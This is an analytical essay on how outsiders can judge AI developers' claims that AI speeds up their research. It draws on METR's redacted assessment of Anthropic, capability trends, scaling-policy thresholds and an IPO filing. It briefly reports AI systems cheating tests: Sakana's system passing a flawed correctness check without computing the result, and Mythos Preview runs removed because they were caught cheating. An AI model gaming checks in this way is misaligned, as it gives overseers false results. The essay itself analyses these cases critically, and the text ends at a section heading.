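Medical journals made drugs look more effective than they did in the FDA's files, while Anthropic's public report made AI's contribution look smaller than it did in the private one. A reader who discounted the public report by a standard amount for sponsorship bias would have ended up further from METR's figure. Turner's team could also average over 74 trials of 12 drugs, while METR compared two versions of one report from one company. METR found a real omission, but a single case can't show how much AI developers' public and private reports usually differ.

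### The dispute over the redactions

METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important material it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

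This is better than ordinary selective reporting, in which readers don't know that anything is missing. METR's readers know roughly where evidence has been left out, and that people outside Anthropic have seen it. They still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on X, as Brinsa recounts. He gave the same reason and added that the details had commercial value. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

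The argument has some force. If the evidence showed which training methods had produced the largest gains, competitors could copy them, and publishing a report about the dangers of rapid progress would then speed it up. The argument is less convincing for summary figures, because a competitor would learn much less from a single number for how fast Anthropic's methods are improving than from a description of the methods. But even a number could show that a line of research was worth pursuing, and only people who have seen the material can judge how much each redacted passage would have revealed. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

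Commercial secrecy would also hide evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR offers some protection against that because it saw the evidence and could warn readers if its conclusions depended on something missing. It gave such a warning, which is a reason to believe the public conclusions fairly reflect what the team saw.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also thought Congress should want to see the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Elected officials could then examine the evidence without exposing it to competitors, provided they kept it confidential. Brinsa is more worried about delay, because if a model is already helping to build its successor, the months between an internal advance and its disclosure may be the only time outsiders could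 still influence what happens next.

The hidden evidence would not necessarily settle the question. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. More reviewers would be especially useful for this kind of evidence because dividing the credit among AI, hiring and other causes depends on judgement. Four authors can easily check whether a line slopes upward, but other experts with the same data might well put AI's share far from 80%.

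### Conflicts of interest and a cancelled check

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The disclosure and the review reduce the concern, but the case shows how few people have the skills to assess a company like this without also being people it would want to hire.

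METR's need for future access is a more lasting problem. It noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies cooperate with it again. This gives an assessor a reason to be polite even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR still published several things that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, including the extent of the redactions and its view that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It may have softened other points, but outsiders can't tell.

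Midway through the work, Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusions. Globaia reports that Anthropic published its own figure in September, in which safety received 6% of the computing power used for research and development in one week of July 2026. The company counted work that helped both goals equally as capabilities work, so 6% is probably too low. The figure has some credibility because it is unflattering to Anthropic. But it covers only one week, Anthropic chose the categories, and without METR's check it remains a self-report.

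## What can outsiders check from public data alone?

METR could study Anthropic's internal data only because the company agreed. Outsiders don't need permission to test released models or analyse figures that developers have published. These tests and figures show that AI has been improving faster since 2024, but not how much of the acceleration comes from AI doing research.

### How long a task can a model do?

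METR introduced its best-known public measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model has a 50% success rate. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours, even if it finishes four-hour tasks in minutes.

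The best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR update, 20 November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Earlier estimates showed slower growth in time horizons. METR first put the doubling time at seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year.

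| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Growth clearly sped up between 2024 and early 2026. The November estimate of growth is no faster than the early 2026 estimate, so this measure shows little sign of further acceleration during the year, although METR changed the tasks between the two estimates.

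A shorter doubling time doesn't necessarily mean faster research either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Very long tasks might also differ little in difficulty. Many people expect that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks will need few new skills to keep going for several months.

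### Why the test is getting harder to run

A test can't measure a model well unless some of its tasks are too hard for that model. As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, and timing three people on a single 100-hour task would take 300 hours of skilled work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and often guessed how long people would need for them. METR's task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

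METR's harder tasks helped, but they make old and new results hard to compare. If the best horizon really was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have passed 70 hours by late November. Results on the new tasks reached at most 27 hours. Either the wide interval for Opus 4.6 or the change of tasks could explain the difference.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error that stretches every horizon equally leaves the growth rate unchanged, but one that grows with task length would change it. That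 could happen if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR.

Outsiders can't rerun the whole test. METR (2026) reported in March that only about 15% of its tasks were public. Keeping the others private stops developers from training models on them, but readers then have to trust METR to some extent. Leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, which METR attributed to apparently legitimate high scores on one group of those tasks.

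Some of the most important research skills are also hard to score, because a person has to judge whether a research idea is any good, while a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't apply to those tasks.

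Horizons on real work appear to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had published about agents inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are uncertain because the extrapolations aren't METR measurements and the companies may define tasks and success differently. But such a large gap is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for 27 hours.

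### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a measure that, unlike a benchmark, doesn't run out of hard questions. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. To measure its loss, a developer gives it text kept out of training and records the probability it assigns to each piece that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction.

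OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He wanted developers to use it for shared safety standards and acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing major results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%.

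Two days later, METR analysed the record by fitting two connected straight lines to the published scores (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

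The ratio is large partly because OpenAI had made little progress on this measure before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If the loss had already been falling by 0.05 a year, which is still slow, the recent fall would be only three times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI help. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then have applied all that human research at once, using computing power it had been unable to put to good use. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default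 explanation. The timing fits well, and the published scores can't rule it out.

The loss record is also a self-report, since OpenAI chose the models and tested them on its own private code. METR could calculate a trend from the scores but couldn't check any of them. Mowshowitz mentions two possible problems: the test set was small, and GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which could affect the scores if nobody corrected for it. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Even so, a series of scores that outsiders can argue about is much more useful than a statement that pretraining is going well.

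Loss also misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards models for good answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) made the same general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December.

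Outsiders can measure this gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that if loss stayed the same, the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models would rise about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (interval 35% to 75%). If closed models are similar, which is uncertain, a record of their loss leaves out roughly half of their progress.

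That may be why measures disagree about 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the trend in OpenAI's loss changes sharply, but that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a similar break. METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, but called this a hypothesis.

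### Three explanations for the Mythos jump

A faster trend reveals little about its cause, as the debate about Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's capability index rose by about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that would have taken about six months on the old trend. Bloggers and forecasters spent the following weeks trying to work out what had caused the faster rise.

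Anthropic may simply have used much more computing power to train Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the model cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. But Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess that training took about 10^27 calculations, which is close to the industry's long-term trend. These public clues conflict, and Anthropic hasn't published the real number.

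The jump may also have been a one-off advance, possibly one that only brought Anthropic level with its competitors. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump, although Forecasting AI Futures suspected errors in the conversion. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line. This is only weak evidence of a one-off jump, because Opus 4.7 was probably a smaller model and Mythos Preview had little time to help build it.

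The third explanation is that AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought this unlikely. An uplift of 1.6, close to Redwood Research's estimate, would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, but the jump implied that its pace had roughly tripled. Anthropic also credited its human researchers. Todd considered a fluke, catching up or extra computing power more plausible, but couldn't rule out that AI had helped.

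Later scores can help separate a one-off jump from a lasting change, but only slowly. At the old pace of about 15 points a year, Anthropic would gain 7.5 points in the six months after the jump, compared with 15 at twice that pace. The difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so it could take several models to tell which pace is right. Extrapolating from a short trend can be badly misleading. Forecasting AI Futures considered what would happen if time horizons doubled every month after Mythos Preview, and found that by the end of 2026 AI would be completing tasks that take people more than five years. The post didn't consider this likely, and METR's highest figure for a public model in November was 27 hours.

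Even a lasting change wouldn't show what caused it. A company that doubled its pace by buying more chips could have the same public scores as one that doubled it by using AI to do research.

Outsiders can learn a little by comparing companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. The research group Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation is a serious alternative to METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, because OpenAI's case shows that a developer's pace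 can double with very little help from AI. METR had internal evidence on the question, but the public can't see most of it.

### Models that never appear on the chart

Public trends also depend on when companies release their models. Suppose a company improves steadily by 15 points a year and releases each model six months after finishing it. Over the next year, it gradually cuts the delay to one month. The public sees 17 months of progress in 12, or about 21 points, so the company appears to have sped up by 40% even though its research pace hasn't changed. If the delay gets longer, public data can hide a real acceleration.

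The estimated speedup depends on which models are included, even when some internal scores are available. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in several ways, including with only public models and with only the largest models of each period. dprkay thought the data fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had estimated 1.9 for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and 1.4 for all developers. All three estimates suggest acceleration, but none separates AI's contribution from other causes.

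### When outsiders can run the work themselves

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote low-level programs for the chips used to train AI. Sakana said these programs could run common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as standard software. Faster programs would make AI research cheaper, so this was a claim about AI speeding up AI development.

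Sakana had also released the programs, and within days users on X had run some of them and found that the results didn't hold up. One program advertised as more than 100 times faster than the ordinary version was actually about three times slower. The users traced the problem to a flaw in Sakana's test, which let some programs pass the correctness check without doing the full calculation. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat and said it would revise its paper.

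Anthropic didn't release the programs behind Mythos Preview's 52-fold average speed-up. It removed the runs in which its own checks caught the model cheating, but outsiders can't find any that those checks missed.

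## Do developers gain more from overstating or understating the speed-up?

A drug sponsor nearly always gains from a favourable result, so readers of its trials know which way to adjust. With AI developers, the direction is harder to tell. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the company's threshold for automated research. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, it told investors that Anthropic had met that threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the system card covered one model, while the filing reflected Anthropic's expectations for its future research. But a developer can also have reasons to report a large speed-up in one document and a small one in another.

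### Reasons to make the speed-up look large

Developers' clearest incentive to overstate the speed-up comes from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October version of the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors. On this reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company raising money for such a plan benefits if investors believe the plan is working.

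That doesn't show that Anthropic wrote its earlier reports for investors. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the filing, and three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. But in the essay Anthropic warns that the eightfold code figure overstates the productivity gain, which would be an unusual warning in a document meant to attract investors. The Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research arm, also promises in its research agenda to share information regularly on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's work.

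Warnings about fast progress can be useful to a company too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the institute's agenda "a positioning play", because Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible developer. A company with that reputation probably has more influence on policy. OpenAI has reused its count of agent-workdays in a post aimed at business customers. Impressive figures may also help with recruiting, though documents that use them that way are harder to find.

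### Reasons to make it look small

Crossing a threshold creates more work for the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists plans for this threshold, including logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The company also plans ambitious security research, deeper testing of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert.

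These duties are real but fairly modest. None requires a pause, and Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026. Anthropic also lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Admitting that it had crossed the threshold would probably have required more of the company under the previous version of the policy, which committed it to stronger safeguards whatever its competitors did.

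Competition with rivals is another reason for developers to say less, and it is the reason Anthropic gave for removing evidence from METR's assessment. A third could be to avoid alarming the public. Mowshowitz thought the October filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. But the filing did include some alarming material. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) lists AI systems acting on their own among the risks in the filing. Zinner quotes another passage, which warns that parts of Anthropic's work might become hard for any group of people "to understand and control".

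The documents contain less evidence that developers understate their progress to avoid regulation. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety, and OpenAI has asked for a rule requiring companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Both companies could still oppose particular rules.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which claimed that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, is the best example of a low number helping a developer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident of this claim than before because its best internal tests could no longer keep up with its models. METR later found that the private version of the report was less reassuring.

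So it helps to ask whether the company would benefit more from overstating or understating the speed-up in each document. The claim that research was "not yet twice as fast" kept Anthropic below its threshold, so it deserves more suspicion than the admission in the same report that AI had sped up research significantly. In the June essay, the caveat about code deserves more trust than the eightfold figure. The statements that work against each document's purpose agree fairly well, and they suggest that the speed-up is real but much smaller than the most quoted numbers. This test is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies, because candor about risk is part of its brand and an admission may do it little harm.

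### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic has rewritten the threshold several times since 2024. The early versions refer to "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in training methods.

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research | Evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerate effective scaling | AI wrote at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code |
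| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two tests, now as separate levels | Code output had only begun to rise |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Claude Opus 4.6 had scored just above the line for ruling out an entry-level researcher |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarified to mean the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | The median estimate in a staff survey was that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity |
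| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI | Staff had estimated a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview |

A company that doubles its pace fits two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, the gain in a single year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

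The July version compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The result depends on when AI help became significant. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year until 2024, 15 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. If AI was already a major cause of the faster pace in 2025, the baseline is 10 and the company has sped up 2.4 times. If it wasn't, and the 2025 pace lasted long enough to count, the baseline is 15 and the company has sped up 1.6 times. Zinner reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI. That may well be right, since METR also thought other factors mattered a lot in late 2025, but it raises the baseline and makes the threshold harder to reach.

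### Was this outcome switching?

In medicine, the auditors' main complaint was that authors changed outcomes without telling anyone. Anthropic publishes a dated log of its policy changes, along with the old versions and, for most updates, a marked-up copy (Anthropic, 2026), so COMPare would have counted these changes as declared.

The timing is more troubling. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote in that log that confidently ruling out the entry-level threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level test from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its main argument for the rewrite was that one careful developer can't keep the world safe if the others race ahead. That explains why Anthropic loosened its commitments, but not why it removed an early warning just as a model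 approached the threshold. In the same document Anthropic suggested that it "may be sensible to add earlier" thresholds with milder consequences, which is close to what it had just dropped.

The April clarification also came after relevant evidence. Anthropic said version 3.0 could be read as meaning either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and that it had meant the pace. If it had meant productivity, the staff survey in its February risk report would have suggested that Opus 4.6 had already reached the threshold. Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. I think that is fair, because version 3.0 referred to "AI progress" and productivity is a poor guide to it. But if a drug company clarified its primary outcome after learning that one reading gave an unwelcome result, auditors would want to know when it had decided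 which reading it meant.

In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on a danger that their rules technically don't cover. Anthropic's November determination is some evidence against the first prediction, since the company declared the threshold met instead of changing it again.

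### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at a pace that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

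The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

If AI tripled a company's pace, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. It would probably be past Google DeepMind's first level, though the word "substantially" in that level is open to interpretation. Two companies could therefore both report that they haven't crossed their top threshold even if their research is speeding up by very different amounts. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2024 has one advantage over Anthropic's wording, because nobody can raise the baseline later by deciding that AI wasn't responsible for a year of fast progress.

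### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed what it told investors about the threshold twice in about two weeks. In its filing of 26 October, it wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic removed the sentence about current models and stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on current models.

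The July policy already counted a doubling that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]", so the company didn't invent this route for investors. There is also a good safety reason for this route. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation. According to Zinner, the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models. If progress in 2027 is only 1.5 times the old pace, readers won't know whether Anthropic made a bad forecast or had expected the doubling later. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety documents could have missed it.

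### What legal liability adds

People who buy shares in a US public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood or misleading omission in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. US law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

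Regulators have acted against false claims about AI. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto had claimed that its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no fine. Its claim was easy to test by counting the orders that needed human help. It would be much harder to prove a claim about research speed-up false, because nobody can measure what Anthropic's research would have achieved without AI.

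Shareholders also have little reason to sue over a warning that proved unnecessary. They usually sue after losing money, often claiming that the company hid risks or inflated its prospects. Anthropic put its statements about the threshold among the risk factors, where lawyers tend to prefer too much disclosure to too little. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to double its pace, but much weaker evidence that the expectation is correct.

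Developers also face some liability for what they say in safety documents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $17 billion according to Rijo.

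### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Readers can't use the drug-trial record to set a standard discount for AI developers' reports, because they can correct for sponsorship bias only if they know which result the sponsor wants.

The lack of a control group also limits what developers could show by publishing their data. Once researchers had the data from Study 329, they could settle whether paroxetine had worked by comparing the adolescents who took it with those on placebo. Even if Anthropic published everything it has, experts would still disagree about how fast it would have moved without AI. A developer could randomly withhold AI from some staff or tasks, but that wouldn't show how a whole company would have spent its money and chips without coding agents.

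A trial also has many patients, so a few unusual ones have little effect on the result, and statisticians can estimate how much of it is luck. Anthropic has only one history, so if its researchers happened to find two excellent training methods in the same spring, that history wouldn't show how often such luck occurs. Including data from other developers helps less than it might seem to, because developers copy one another's methods and buy similar chips.

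Medical measures also stay useful much longer than AI tests do. Researchers could judge Study 329 in 2015 by the same depression scale that its planners had chosen in the 1990s. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was at or near the maximum on most tasks in one of Anthropic's research tests. A developer that registered such a test a year ahead might have good reason to replace it before the results came in. A changed measure is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith in AI than in medicine, but frequent changes also give a developer more chances to choose a convenient replacement.

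Finally, no agency has to approve a developer's account of its own research, whereas a drug company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug. The SEC reviews companies' filings, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic decided for itself in August that it had not met its threshold, and in November that it had.

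## How much should a single claim change an outsider's estimate?

No regulator checks developers' accounts of their own research, so readers have to weigh each one themselves. They can do this by estimating the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a company would publish an impressive figure 90% of the time if AI had doubled the pace of its research, and 60% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio is 1.5, so the figure is weak evidence of a doubling even if the company calculated it correctly.

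Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, so the inputs below are illustrative. They show which assumptions matter most.

### Updating from prior odds

The odds that a claim is true after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by the study's likelihood ratio (Pauker, 2005, *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*). A typical medical study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16. Someone who starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) should end at 94% (16 to 1), and someone who starts at 10% (1 to 9) should end at 64% (16 to 9).

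This assumes that researchers report whatever they find. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, added a bias term, *u*, for the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive, perhaps by changing a definition or leaving out some of the data. Of the 36 antidepressant trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, journals presented 11 as positive, which makes *u* about 0.31.

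If *P* is the power and *F* is the false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio of a positive report becomes:

[P + u(1 − P)] ÷ [F + u(1 − F)]

With *u* at 0.5, a true claim leads to a positive report 90% of the time (the 80% the study detects, plus half of the 20% it misses). A false claim does so 52.5% of the time. The ratio is only about 1.7, so a reader who started at 50% should end at 63%.

| Bias (*u*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 50% | Belief after starting at 10% |
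|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 85% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 72% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 54% | 12% |

A developer that polls more staff or counts its code more precisely does little to strengthen its claim unless readers also have reason to think the bias is small. Even a study with no honest mistakes could not have a ratio above 1/*u*, which is 2 when *u* is 0.5.

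Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that in Ioannidis's 2005 model, even a bias term *u* of 0.1 removes most of a study's value as evidence, and that the model considers only whether a result was significant, not how strong it was. Ioannidis (2007) replied that many studies have found strong bias in research, so a model should include it. Goodman and Greenland have a good case against treating the model as proof that most findings are false, since that conclusion depends heavily on the assumed inputs. But leaving *u* out would be a mistake for a self-report, because an interested party has chosen the data, the analysis and the wording. Ioannidis (2005) expected more bias where researchers have a financial interest or a lot of freedom in their methods, and gave artificial intelligence as an example of that freedom.

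The average bias in company-funded medical studies can't serve as a fixed discount on AI developers' reports, because a developer may want its speed-up to look large or small. It also doesn't give a single value of *u* for drug trials. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results, so *u* would be 0.27 if half of the independent studies were favourable and 0.63 if 70% were.

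A claim can also be worth acting on even if it is probably false. Pauker notes that doctors may reasonably use a treatment of modest risk for a serious disease even if the chance that it works is well below 50%. The same reasoning could justify modest precautions against very fast AI progress.

### Choosing among many measures

Suppose AI has no effect on a developer's research, and the developer tracks ten independent measures that each have a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If AI did have an effect, and each measure had an 80% chance of looking impressive, at least one almost certainly would. So if the developer publishes only its best measure, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5, although a reader who doesn't know about the other nine might think it was 16.

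Using two independent measures instead of one raises the risk of a false positive to about 10%, according to FDA guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *False-positive psychology* (2011) used simulations and two experiments to show how easily researchers can get false positives if they don't have to disclose their choices about data and analysis.

Measures from one company are probably correlated, which lowers this risk. If the measures follow a normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the risk falls from 40% to about 25%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 12%. If the ten measures are perfectly correlated, they amount to a single measure and the risk is 5%.

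Correlation also makes agreement between measures less convincing. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* (2026) gives the example of two uncorrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of misleading. Both would mislead in only one in 1,600 trials, but this becomes more likely as the correlation rises. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* suggests counting a result as positive only if enough of a study's measures succeed. With ten measures, keeping the risk of a false positive below 5% would take three successes if the measures were independent and four if their correlation were 0.5.

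Anthropic wrote in June that its rise in code output "lines up with subjective impressions" of large productivity gains. But employees who see themselves merging far more code will probably report higher productivity for that reason. With a likelihood ratio of 1.7 each, the two measures would have a combined ratio of 2.9 if they were independent, but still 1.7 if the staff were only reacting to the code.

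### When silence counts against a developer

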